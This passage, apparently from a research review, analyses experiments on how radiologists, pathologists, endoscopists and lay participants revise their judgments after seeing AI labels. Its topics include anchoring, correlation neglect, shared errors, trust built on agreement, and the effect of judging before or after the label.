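Giving sound evidence from the AI too little weight cannot, on its own, make a radiologist's assessment worse than it would be without the AI. The assessment still moves in the right direction, though not far enough, and if it moves enough to change the decision, the change is correct. But the radiologists' assessments did get worse in some cases, especially when the AI's estimates were in the uncertain middle range.

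Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a second mistake. The radiologist and the AI had looked at the same X-ray, so the radiologist's opinion already included much of the AI's evidence. But in the best-fitting model, radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. This is the same correlation neglect as in Amin and colleagues' physician example, but with estimates from practising doctors.

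Treating shared evidence as new can even move a judgment in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow puts the probability at 50%, and the AI estimates 30%. Because 30% is high compared with the average patient, a radiologist who treats it as new evidence will raise that probability, to about 59% with the estimated weights. But if the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a shadow like this is a sign of disease, 30% is a reason for doubt, and the radiologist should go below 50%. In the data, radiologists who saw an AI estimate between 20% and 60% gave higher probabilities on average, whereas correct updating would have lowered them.

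The explanation depends on some strong assumptions. Agarwal and colleagues could not observe what a radiologist had noticed in an X-ray, so they used the probabilities the radiologist reported without AI as a stand-in. If those probabilities leave out some of the information the radiologist and the AI have in common, the model's estimate of how much of the AI's evidence was new will be wrong. They also did not specify these models before running the experiment. The failure to improve on average and the harm from uncertain estimates do not depend on these assumptions or models.

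The AI in this study gave a probability, not just a label. A label of "no disease" could mean a 2% or a 45% chance of disease, so a radiologist who sees only the label cannot tell how strongly the AI's estimate contradicts their own judgment. But seeing the percentage did not prevent the mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude from their data that most patients would be best served by a decision from a radiologist alone or the AI alone, and only rarely by one from a radiologist who has seen the AI's estimate.

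### Sensible revision

When a label disagreed with their first judgment, people in the ten datasets adopted correct labels more often than wrong ones. The radiologists became more accurate with AI on cases they had been unsure about, and less accurate on cases where they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. A radiologist who considered the AI's label only when unsure would have kept the gain in accuracy and avoided much of the loss.

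Endoscopists routinely make decisions about bowel lesions, so they might be expected to revise their diagnoses well. Two of the ten datasets come from a 2022 experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Ten expert and eleven less experienced endoscopists watched 504 video clips, each showing a lesion, and gave a diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same lesions again with advice from an AI that was right 79% of the time.

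If the endoscopists used that advice well, replacing their revisions with a tie-breaker should gain little. It gained 2.2 points for the experts and 1.1 points for the less experienced group, though the second figure is compatible with no gain. These are among the smaller gains in the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, but the experts' gain was small mainly because they disagreed with the AI on only 20% of lesions. For every 100 disagreements, the tie-breaker gained them about 11 right answers, roughly the average for the ten datasets. The less experienced group disagreed with the AI on 25% of lesions and gained only about 4 or 5 right answers per 100 disagreements. They may have been more open to good advice, but their tie-breakers were also less experienced and so easier to match. The comparison is therefore some evidence that the less experienced group revised sensibly, but little evidence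 that the experts did.

### The pull of the label under time pressure

Other evidence suggests that people can move towards a label too readily, especially when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images.

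Final estimates depended almost as much on the AI (a coefficient of 0.44) as on the expert's own earlier estimate (0.55). With the countdown, the coefficient for the AI rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for the expert's earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A separate measure of reliance, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. These weights are well above the 0.3 that people usually give to advice.

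The AI reduced the experts' average error but did not clearly improve their decisions. One kind of genetic test requires a tumour share of at least 25%, so the researchers also checked which side of that threshold each estimate fell on. In 67 of 560 cases, the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's were on opposite sides, and the expert switched to the AI's side. Of these changes, 29 were correct and 38 were mistakes. Average error can fall without more decisions being right because an estimate far from the threshold can improve a lot without changing the decision, and one close to it can change the decision by moving only slightly.

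The 38 mistakes are 7% of all estimates made with AI. This percentage can't be compared with the 20% of wrong labels that people adopted in the ten datasets, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or already agreed with the expert. The countdown did not make such mistakes more common (there were 19 with it and 19 without), but the mistaken estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it.

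The study's design could make the experts look more dependent on the AI than they were. An expert who ignored the AI and looked at the image again would give a somewhat different answer from two weeks earlier. The new answer and the AI's would both reflect what was in the image, so they would be correlated even after allowing for the old answer, and the AI's answer would get a positive coefficient. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how large this effect is.

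The reliance measure also ignores direction. It divides the size of the expert's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the AI:

|F − I| / (|F − A| + |F − I|).

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and then goes down to 10% gets a score of 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, even though the expert moved away from the AI's estimate. The ordinary weight of advice would be −0.5. If a countdown makes estimates more erratic, the score can rise without anyone trusting the AI more.

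Greater reliance under time pressure can also be justified. Without AI, the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points, an increase of 13%. By the formula for the best weight, the expert's own estimate should then lose about a fifth of its weight relative to the AI's. The ratio of the two coefficients fell by only slightly more than that, a quarter, from 1.39 to 1.04. Hua and colleagues also found greater reliance under time pressure, in an experiment that recorded both answers on the same trial. Their participants had less time to look at the faces, and so had less reason to prefer their own answer. To show that time pressure makes people rely on the label too much, an experiment would need to find that they switch more often than the drop in their own accuracy justifies.

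## When the label agrees: shared errors and trust in the classifier

People rarely recheck an item when the classifier's label matches their own answer, even though both may be wrong, because a match, unlike a mismatch, gives no sign of an error. A match can also affect how people treat the classifier's labels on later items, because people who never learn the right answers may judge a classifier by how often it agrees with them.

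### A label that appears only after a disagreement

In the main face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 86 participants each judged 40 pairs of faces without a label, 40 with the algorithm's label beside the faces, and 40 in a judge-first procedure. In the judge-first procedure, participants saw the label only if it disagreed with their answer, so nothing prompted them to reconsider when it agreed. They knew this rule, so they could take the absence of a label as agreement. They also knew that the algorithm made mistakes, but not how many.

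The percentages that Kokje and colleagues report correspond to these counts for the 3,440 decisions in the judge-first procedure:

| | Algorithm right (3,182) | Algorithm wrong (258) |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment matched the algorithm | 2,844 | 66 |
| Mismatch, and the person switched | 200 | 31 |
| Mismatch, and the person kept the first judgment | 138 | 161 |

Participants changed their answer in 231 of the 530 mismatches (43.58%). They adopted 59% of the correct labels they saw and 16% of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.2, compared with 0.43 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. Their final accuracy was 93.17%, compared with 92.5% for the algorithm. The difference is 23 decisions, which is weak evidence that people and the algorithm together do better than the algorithm alone.

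When a first judgment matched the algorithm's label, that was good evidence it was right. First judgments were right 88.3% of the time overall and 97.7% of the time when they matched. But the 66 shared errors (1.92% of all decisions) made up 28% of the mistakes that remained at the end, and nothing in the procedure prompted anyone to look at those pairs again. Showing the label after every judgment would not have exposed these errors, because the label would only have confirmed the wrong answer.

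Seeing an AI agree may even discourage people from reconsidering their answers. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) asked people whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, showed them an AI's answer, and let them change their own. Participants changed 0.3% of their answers when the AI agreed. In a separate experiment, people who could reconsider without seeing anyone else's answer changed 3.97%. Some of those changes were probably slips or new mistakes, but people who have just seen the AI agree will seldom correct a shared error unprompted.

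### Did showing the label later reduce overreliance?

Kokje and colleagues report that both kinds of reliance error were less common when participants judged the faces first and saw the algorithm's label only if it disagreed with them than when the label appeared beside the faces from the start. Underreliance fell from 5.58% of decisions to 4.01%, and overreliance from 2.12% to 0.9%. But counting the errors that participants shared with the algorithm reverses the overreliance result. Participants then agreed with a wrong algorithm in 2.82% of decisions in the judge-first procedure, compared with 2.12% when they saw the label from the start. They were also significantly less accurate in the judge-first procedure on pairs that the algorithm got wrong.

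The 2.12% overreliance figure includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, while the 0.9% figure includes only people who gave up a right answer.

The first judgments give a rough baseline, with errors on 66 of the 258 pairs that the algorithm got wrong. If people who saw the label from the start would have made about as many mistakes alone, wrong labels added only about 7 of their 73 errors. In the judge-first procedure, wrong labels added 31. The same calculation for the pairs that the algorithm got right suggests that the label corrected about 146 of 338 mistakes when it appeared with the faces and 200 when it appeared after a mismatch. The label therefore seems to have both corrected and caused more mistakes when it appeared just after people had given a different answer.

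This runs against Kokje and colleagues' own conclusion that people followed the algorithm less when its advice came later. They compared how often people agreed with the labels they saw. In the judge-first procedure, people saw a label only when it contradicted the judgment they had already made, so a lower rate of agreement was to be expected. Across all decisions, including those where no label appeared, final answers agreed with the algorithm more often in the judge-first procedure (91.3%, compared with 89.0%).

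The correction is only approximate, because people who expect a warning about disagreements may take less care over their first judgment. If so, they would have made fewer than 66 mistakes without the warnings. Accuracy on the same pairs in the condition without labels would be a better baseline. Estimates for the pairs the algorithm got wrong are also imprecise, because each participant saw only three of them among the 40 pairs in each condition.

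### Confidence after a disagreement

After each mismatch in the judge-first procedure, participants rated their confidence in their final judgment from 1 to 7. They were more confident when they rightly rejected a label than when they wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected one. But when they rightly accepted a label, they were no more confident than when they made either error. Kokje and colleagues take this as a sign that people are sceptical of the algorithm once they have formed their own view.

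Another explanation for the low confidence of people who switched is that they had just learned they might have misjudged the faces, and had only the algorithm's label to support their new answer. Low confidence is then reasonable even when the switch is correct. It is more useful to compare people who rightly kept their first judgment with people who wrongly kept it, because neither group gave the algorithm any weight. Those who were right were more confident, so a confidence rating after a mismatch gives some information about whether to trust a person's decision to keep their answer.

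Participants gave no ratings after matches, so it is unknown whether they had any doubt about the 66 shared errors. If they did, asking for a rating before showing the label could identify matches that deserve a second look. If they were confident, only an independent opinion or a check against the correct answer would help. The participants were members of the public, and people who compare faces for a living may respond differently.

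### Asking for the label

Another way to let people judge for themselves is to show the label only on request. In the first experiment by Kokje and colleagues, 80 people could press a key to see the algorithm's answer, and did so for 26.51% of pairs. They agreed with the label more often when they asked for it than when it appeared automatically, mainly on pairs the algorithm got right. When they did not ask, they avoided being misled by wrong labels but missed correct ones that could have fixed their mistakes. Overall accuracy was no better or worse than when the label was always visible.

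In the second experiment, with 77 people, the label was always visible and people could request the algorithm's similarity score for the two faces. They requested it for 12.6% of pairs, and when they did, they were *less* likely to follow the label. Kokje and colleagues infer that people ask for a label when they are undecided and for supporting information when they doubt the label.

When people get the classifier's help only by asking for it, they have to suspect a mistake first, so a confident wrong answer can go uncorrected even when the classifier is right. A procedure that reveals every mismatch would expose that mistake, but neither procedure exposes errors that the person and the classifier share.

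### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Over many items, people also form an opinion of the classifier. With feedback, they can count its mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model to its accuracy within a few rounds. Examiners rarely get such feedback, because they usually don't find out when they have let an impostor through.

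Without feedback, how often the classifier agrees with the person is still a clue to its accuracy. If h and a are again the accuracies of the person and the classifier, and their errors are independent, the match rate is

m = ha + (1 − h)(1 − a).

The usefulness of this clue depends on how good the person is.

| Person's accuracy | Match rate with a 60% accurate classifier | Match rate with an 80% accurate classifier |
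|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% |
| 95% | 59% | 77% |

Someone who is guessing matches about half the labels whether the classifier is good or bad, so they learn nothing from the match rate. For a person who is right 70% of the time, a 20-point difference in the classifier's accuracy changes the match rate by only 8 points. Over 50 items, chance typically moves the match rate by about 7 points, so the person needs to see many more items to notice the difference.

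The match rate also understates the accuracy of a good classifier. A perfect classifier would match this person only 70% of the time, and someone who took the match rate for accuracy could never discover that the classifier was better than they were. A person who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the equation for a:

a = (m − (1 − h)) / (2h − 1).

A match rate of 62% then gives (0.62 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 80%. Few people are likely to do this calculation, but they can get some of the same benefit by giving more weight to matches and mismatches on answers they are confident about. A match is much stronger evidence about the classifier when the person's answer is 95% likely to be right than when it is a guess. Someone who weights answers this way is relying mostly on the bottom row of the table.

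In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) tested whether people use their own confidence in this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, chose the fuller box and stated their confidence. A recorded voice, presented as one of several advisers, then named a box, and participants gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that first answers were right about 71% of the time. In each of three experiments, roughly half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong.

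The first experiment had 46 participants, and the advisers' errors were independent of theirs. Advisers were right either 80% or 60% of the time. Even without feedback, the more accurate advisers had more influence on final answers. Advisers who were always right when they said they were sure also had more influence than those whose stated confidence was uninformative. Trust ratings showed the same two tendencies, but without feedback neither was statistically reliable. Over about a hundred encounters with each adviser, people could evidently learn something about the adviser's quality from their own judgments alone.

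### How a shared bias earns trust

Independence matters here as much as it does for a single match. Suppose an examiner judges 1,000 pairs of faces and gets 700 right. Most of the examiner's mistakes come from paying too much attention to hairstyles. One classifier ignores hair and is right 80% of the time. Another has learned to rely on hair, much as the examiner does, and is right 60% of the time. The table uses the agreement rates of two advisers from Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment.

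| | Classifier that ignores hair | Classifier that relies on hair |
|---|---|---|
| Matches when the examiner is right (700 pairs) | 550 | 550 |
| Matches when the examiner is wrong (300 pairs) | 50 | 250 |
| Match rate | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Share of matches that are right | 92% | 69% |

The classifiers differ only on the 300 pairs that the examiner gets wrong. The classifier that ignores hair contradicts 250 of those answers, and without feedback, each correction looks to the examiner like a classifier mistake. An examiner who judges the classifiers by how often they agree with their own answers will therefore prefer the one that relies on hair. The examiner is right 70% of the time overall but only 69% of the time when this classifier agrees, so its agreement is slight evidence against the examiner's answer.

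Counting only the examiner's confident answers narrows the gap between the two classifiers, but the worse one still looks better. Suppose the examiner is confident about 500 answers, of which 450 are right, and unsure about the other 500, of which 250 are right. If each classifier's agreement depends only on whether the examiner is right, the classifier that relies on hair matches 79% of the confident answers and the one that ignores hair matches 72%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 7. If hairstyles make the examiner confident in wrong answers, the gap grows again.

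Pescetelli and Yeung found much the same pattern in another 46 people, who met four advisers, one for each combination of high or low accuracy and high or low agreement. Without feedback, participants' trust ratings depended on how often an adviser agreed with them and showed no effect of accuracy. Agreement also had a large effect on their final answers, while accuracy had a weaker, borderline effect. Feedback reduced the appeal of agreement, and accuracy then had the larger effect on both measures, but between equally accurate advisers, participants still preferred those who agreed with them more often.

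The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly, with 48 people in the analysis. All three advisers were right about 70% of the time and agreed with participants about 58% of the time, but they differed in when they agreed. When a participant's first answer was right, one adviser agreed with 80% of confident answers and 60% of unsure ones, another did the reverse, and a third agreed with 70% of both. Without feedback, participants trusted the adviser who agreed more often with their confident answers over the one who agreed evenly, but with feedback they trusted the adviser who favored confident answers least.

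The number of agreements cannot explain these differences, because the totals were equal. The results fit imperfectly with the idea that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If they do, people without feedback should have given the lowest trust ratings to the adviser who supported their unsure answers. Instead, they rated that adviser slightly higher than the even-handed one, and their ratings of that adviser did not differ reliably from their ratings of the one who supported their confident answers.

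Participants in these experiments heard human voices. Lu and Yin (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, 2021) found a similar habit with machine advice in three randomised experiments. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it had agreed with them on tasks they felt confident about. Their confidence when they disagreed with the model also influenced this effect.

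The effect of agreement changed once people saw a summary of the classifier's performance. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025), which reuses data from one of the experiments, reports that this experiment varied agreement and accuracy separately, setting each at 80% or 50%. People can compare an accuracy figure with their own impression of the classifier, even if they never learn which labels were wrong. But the figure does not show whether the classifier makes the same errors they do, so they cannot use it to judge how strongly agreement suggests that a label is correct.

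### Drifting towards a biased classifier

A person can also acquire a classifier's bias through repeated contact with it. Glickman and Sharot showed fifty people groups of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more happy or more sad on average. Half the groups were more sad, but people showed a slight bias, choosing "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

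The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When individual answers are hard to predict, a network can improve its score by favouring the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by retraining the network. It reproduced a 3-point lean towards "more sad" exactly when the training answers were otherwise correct, but classified every group as "more sad" when trained on random answers with the same lean.

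New participants first judged 150 groups of faces alone. Then, in each of 300 rounds, they recorded a first judgment, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of the rounds where the two answers differed. More importantly, their first judgments, made before they saw the network's answer for that group, shifted toward "more sad". They gave that answer 49.9% of the time alone, 50.7% in the first block with the network and 61.4% in the last block.

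A judge-first procedure therefore protects a judgment from the label on the same item but not from the labels on earlier items. After a few hundred rounds, the participants' answers were no longer independent of the network, even though they made each first judgment without seeing its answer. This makes shared errors more likely. It also raises the match rate, because a person and a network that are both biased towards "more sad" will agree more often by chance. With the figures above, chance agreement would rise by about 3.5 points without either becoming more accurate. A person who treats agreement as a sign of accuracy could then take the increase caused by their own drift as further evidence that the network is reliable.

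The change in how often people answered "more sad" is a change in response bias, which could come from a shifted criterion without any change in how the faces looked to them. The change might also have been a reasonable response to what participants believed. Glickman and Sharot point out that someone who thinks the AI is better at the task has good reason to learn from it. A person who notices that a trusted source keeps answering "more sad" might sensibly conclude that sad groups are more common than they had thought. The mistake would then be trusting the source. When participants worked with an accurate AI, their judgments improved.

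Participants who saw other people's answers did not drift, but those people were also less biased than the network, so there was less bias to pick up. Two further conditions misstated the source of the answers to separate the effect of the answers from the effect of their supposed source. Participants drifted less than the original group when they saw the network's answers but thought a person gave them, and also when they saw human answers but thought an AI gave them. Both the stronger bias in the network's answers and the belief that a machine produced them seem to have contributed to the drift.

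### Agreement from machines and from people

*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* (Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues, 2026) reports a different balance between human and machine influence. In the study, 60 people played an assistant physician choosing between two diagnoses. They saw one symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses by human or AI clinicians. They knew that the symptom and each diagnosis were right two-thirds of the time, and that the clinicians had independent information.

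The shared diagnosis is 80% likely to be right if one clinician agrees with the symptom and 89% likely if two do, whether the clinicians are people or machines. Zhong and colleagues call the effect of this evidence informational influence. They call any extra weight that people give to one of two equally accurate sources normative influence, and attribute it to the social influence of other people.

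AI and human clinicians had similar informational influence, but people gave human clinicians some extra weight. That extra weight disappeared in a second study, where accuracy varied between sources. Participants in that study gave advice in general less weight than the statistics justified, perhaps because they had to consider each source's accuracy as well as the majority view.

Participants may have given humans extra weight for a reason that isn't social: they might have doubted that an AI clinician was as accurate as the instructions claimed. Such doubts could also help reconcile this study with Glickman and Sharot's, where the AI label increased influence. Zhong and colleagues gave everyone the same stated accuracy, while Glickman and Sharot's participants knew only that an algorithm had learned the task, and may have assumed that it was better than a person. Zhong and colleagues also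 measured decisions about the current case, while Glickman and Sharot measured a gradual change over hundreds of cases.

### A model of reliability ratings

If matches raise trust and mismatches lower it, a model should be able to track a person's opinion of a classifier from one item to the next. Van der Meer, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions*, using the reliability ratings that participants gave after each block of 28 faces in Roeder and colleagues' EEG experiment. Some participants' ratings rose and fell sharply.

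The classical way to model such ratings is a Markov random walk. The person always holds one definite opinion, say "60 to 70", and at each moment has some probability of moving to a neighbouring level. If φ is the list of probabilities for all the levels, it changes over time according to

φ(t) = e^(tK) φ(0),

where the matrix K contains the rates of moving up and down. A rating simply reports the opinion that the person already holds.

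Van der Meer and colleagues instead use a quantum random walk, based on the same idea of an undecided state that others have used to explain interference effects. Between ratings, the person has no definite opinion. The model divides the scale into ten levels and gives each an amplitude, whose squared size is the probability of a rating at that level. The amplitudes ψ change according to

ψ(t) = e^(−iHγt) ψ(0),

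where γ sets the speed and the matrix H determines how amplitude moves between levels. The i makes the amplitudes behave like waves, which can rise, fall and interfere with each other.

The model uses a different matrix H for each kind of trial. After a match, the values along its diagonal increase from −4.5α to 4.5α, which pushes the wave towards higher ratings. After a mismatch, they decrease from 4.5β to −4.5β, which pushes the wave towards lower ratings. If the person didn't answer in time, the diagonal values are all equal and the wave only spreads. A fourth parameter, σ, controls how easily amplitude passes between neighbouring levels. When the person gives a rating, the model re-centres the wave on that rating and starts the next block from there.

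The model's average error was between 3 and 6 points on the 100-point scale when α, β, γ and σ were fitted separately to each participant. Van der Meer and colleagues did not report fitting a Markov model to the same ratings, so we can't tell whether the quantum model fits better, or by how much.

An error of 3 to 6 points is also hard to judge without a simpler baseline. The model starts each block from the person's latest actual rating, so it only has to predict the change over 28 faces. A rule that repeated the previous rating might do fairly well for people whose ratings barely moved. The fit cannot confirm that matches raise ratings and mismatches lower them, because the researchers built that assumption into the model by allowing only positive values of α and β.

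The group had earlier concluded that a quantum model predicted ratings better than a Markov model (Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues, 2023, *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions*). Seven people took part, but the paper shows only one person's results. The researchers chose the parameters by trial and error instead of formal fitting. The quantum model did better early on, when that person's ratings swung up and down, and the Markov model seemed to suit the later, steadier ratings.

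The quantum model also had an advantage in the comparison because an extra parameter let amplitude jump directly between the highest and lowest ratings, while the Markov model could move only one level at a time. A reviewer of *A Quantum Model of Trust Calibration in Human–AI Interactions* pointed out this difference and called the results very preliminary.

A simple updating rule can explain sharp swings in ratings without a quantum model. Suppose a person thinks the AI is 80% reliable and, after every mismatch, lowers that estimate by a tenth of its current value. Three mismatches in a row lower it to 58%, and a run of matches can raise it again. Under such a rule, two blocks with the same number of matches can end in quite different ratings, depending on the order. A fair test would use the same starting ratings for this rule, the quantum model, and a Markov model with separate rates for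 matches and mismatches, then compare their predictions for blocks not used to fit them.

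## Judging before or after the label: effects on accuracy and reliance

An organisation that asks people to check a classifier has to decide whether they see the label before or after making their own judgment. A label shown first can act as an anchor, pulling the final answer towards it. When people judge first, they have to weigh the label against an answer they have already given. The cleanest way to compare the two is to give two groups the same items and labels and change only the order. The face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues also changed whether people saw a label at all, because its judge-first procedure showed labels only after a mismatch.

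### The pull of a label shown with the item

Howard and colleagues measured how a label affects people's judgments when it appears together with the item. They analyzed responses from 343 volunteers who judged on paper whether 12 difficult pairs of faces showed the same person. One group of 120 saw only the faces. The others saw each pair with the words "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, and believed that a computer or another person had made that decision. Each pair had one label in half of the questionnaires and the opposite label in the other half, so the labels were right half the time and differences between the faces could not explain the labels' effect.

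| | No label | Label "same" | Label "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered "same" when the pair showed one person | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Answered "same" when the pair showed two people | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.38 |
| Criterion | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.27 |

Volunteers answered "same" more often when the label said "same", whether or not the label was correct. The labels shifted their criterion for answering "same", but the small differences in d′, which measures how well they could tell the two kinds of pair apart, could be due to chance. This counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that labels draw attention away from the faces, which should have lowered d′. Volunteers were right about 7 percentage points more often with a correct label than with an incorrect one. On the seven-point certainty scale, labels shifted answers by an average of 0.39 of a step.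 Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a full step, which is true near the middle of the scale.

Moving the criterion is not a mistake in itself. It is exactly what a person should do with an informative label. If the label is right with probability a, the best response in the standard signal detection model is to move the criterion towards it by

ln(a / (1 − a)) / d′.

For a label that is right 95% of the time and a person with a d′ of 1.39, the ideal criterion shift is 2.1 in each direction. The volunteers shifted theirs by about 0.11, which would be ideal for a label that is right 54% of the time. Their labels were right half the time, so this was slightly too much, but it would have been far too little for a good classifier. People who shifted their criterion further for a good classifier would make better decisions without seeing the faces any more clearly, because the label would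 give them extra information.

The volunteers moved their criterion by nearly the same amount for labels from people and from computers, although 18% said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone and only 8% said this of computers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* did find a difference between the two sources when a second reader gave an opinion after an AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not correct enough of them.

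### Early experiments on order

None of the volunteers in the face experiment answered before seeing the label, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first would have protected them. Green and Chen (2019) tested this in *The principles and limits of algorithm-in-the-loop decision making*, where participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested before trial. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants who gave an estimate both before and after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) notes that the gain was marginal, and an earlier experiment by Fogliato in a similar setting found no difference between the orders.

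Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, treated judging first as one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that interrupt people before they quickly accept a recommendation. Participants had to find and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a dish. When the AI was wrong, people who had answered first did better and followed it less often than people who saw its recommendation from the start, though they still sometimes followed it. As a group, forcing functions reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. The forcing functions mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants tended to prefer the designs they performed worse with.

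### Veterinary radiologists

The participants in these experiments were members of the public, but Fogliato and colleagues recruited 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to examine X-rays of 40 dogs. For each dog, the radiologists said whether each of 33 findings was present, how likely it was, and whether they would want a colleague's opinion. The AI gave a confidence score for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray (the one-step procedure). The other eight gave their own answers for all 33 findings, then clicked a button to reveal the AI's output and could revise their answers (the two-step procedure).

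Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the one-step group and 89% in the two-step group. Most of this agreement was on findings that were obviously absent. On findings the AI had flagged, one-step radiologists answered "present" 71% of the time and two-step radiologists 65%.

The two-step radiologists changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. When their first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's about 5% of the time, adding 47 findings it had flagged and removing 18 it had not. Those 47 additions are about 4% of the flagged findings the group judged, so these radiologists must have called about 61% of the flagged findings present before they saw the flags. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the flags raised agreement by about 10 points when shown with the X-ray and about 4 points when shown afterwards.

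Radiologists' answers near the flagging threshold also suggest anchoring. The AI marks a finding with a triangle at 60% confidence but not at 59%, though the two are practically the same. Among one-step radiologists, the share answering "present" rose from 20% for findings just below the threshold to 48% for those just above it. In the two-step group, it rose from 25% to 40%. The two-step group's rise probably reflects differences between the findings more than the influence of the flags, since this group revised almost none of its answers.

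Order mattered mostly for less serious and less clear findings. For flagged findings that needed no urgent care, the one-step group answered "present" 76% of the time and the two-step group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The gap was 9 points for findings on which radiologists often disagree and close to zero for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues did this analysis after seeing the main results, but it makes sense that radiologists would depend less on a flag for a finding they would have looked for anyway.

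Overall accuracy was 91% in the one-step group, 90% in the two-step group and 94% for the AI alone. However, a radiologist who left every answer at the default "no" would have scored 93%, because only 7% of the findings were present. Accuracy on the findings where experts usually agree is more informative, because the correct answers are more dependable there.

| | One-step | Two-step |
|---|---|---|
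| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, seeing the label first raises accuracy by 2 points when the AI is right and lowers it by 4 when the AI is wrong, so it helps overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94% of the time, the net gain is about 1.6 points, even though the radiologists follow more of its mistakes. The 4-point loss is no larger than its margin of error, so the two-thirds threshold is very approximate.

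The radiologists rarely asked for a second opinion, but the two groups did so in different situations. When radiologists saw a finding that the AI had not flagged, the one-step group asked for a colleague's view 11% of the time and the two-step group 6%. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both called a finding present, the one-step group asked less often than the two-step group (1% versus 3%). Fogliato and colleagues infer that the one-step group took the AI's answers more seriously. Radiologists who have already answered may dismiss a conflicting answer from the AI as a mistake instead of asking a colleague about it. But some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, and the groups were so small that a few people's habits could explain the difference.

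Answering first took no more time on average. Both groups spent a little over three minutes per image, with large differences between individuals. But answering first did make the AI seem less useful. Two-step radiologists said it had helped on 17% of images, compared with 36% for one-step radiologists, though this difference was not statistically reliable. The two-step group also rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2), which is understandable because they saw its advice only after judging the image themselves.

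### Wrong advice about defendants

Agudo and colleagues made the classifier's errors easier to spot. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain each read about three criminal cases. The seven witness statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A simulated AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

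One group saw the AI's rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment with the rating hidden. The other group gave their own judgment first and then confirmed or changed the AI's rating. Both groups could answer "high", "medium" or "low", and only the answer that fitted the witness statements counted as correct.

| Case in which the AI was wrong | Judge-first | AI first |
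|---|---|---|
| Correct in their own judgment | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 43.2% | 34.2% |

The large difference in the first row is between people who had not yet seen the wrong rating and people who had. It shows that the rating reduced accuracy, but not that judging first protects anyone from it. In the second row, both groups had seen the wrong rating, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. In the judge-first group, seventeen fewer people were correct after seeing the rating than before.

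Only 10 of the 74 people in the judge-first group accepted the AI's wrong rating, compared with 15 of 76 in the other group. The remaining errors were "medium" answers, a compromise between the AI's rating and the seven witnesses it contradicted. In the judge-first group, 32 people gave this answer. The experiment can't show which side they would have chosen in a yes-or-no decision.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries judged guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's rating was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI pointed to guilt, people who had not yet seen the AI's rating put guilt at 18.1 on average, compared with 28.2 for people who had seen it. When the witnesses pointed to guilt but the AI pointed to innocence, the averages were 79.8 for people who had not yet seen the rating and 70.8 for those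 who had. A wrong rating moved people's judgments by 9 or 10 points, even after it had disappeared from the screen.

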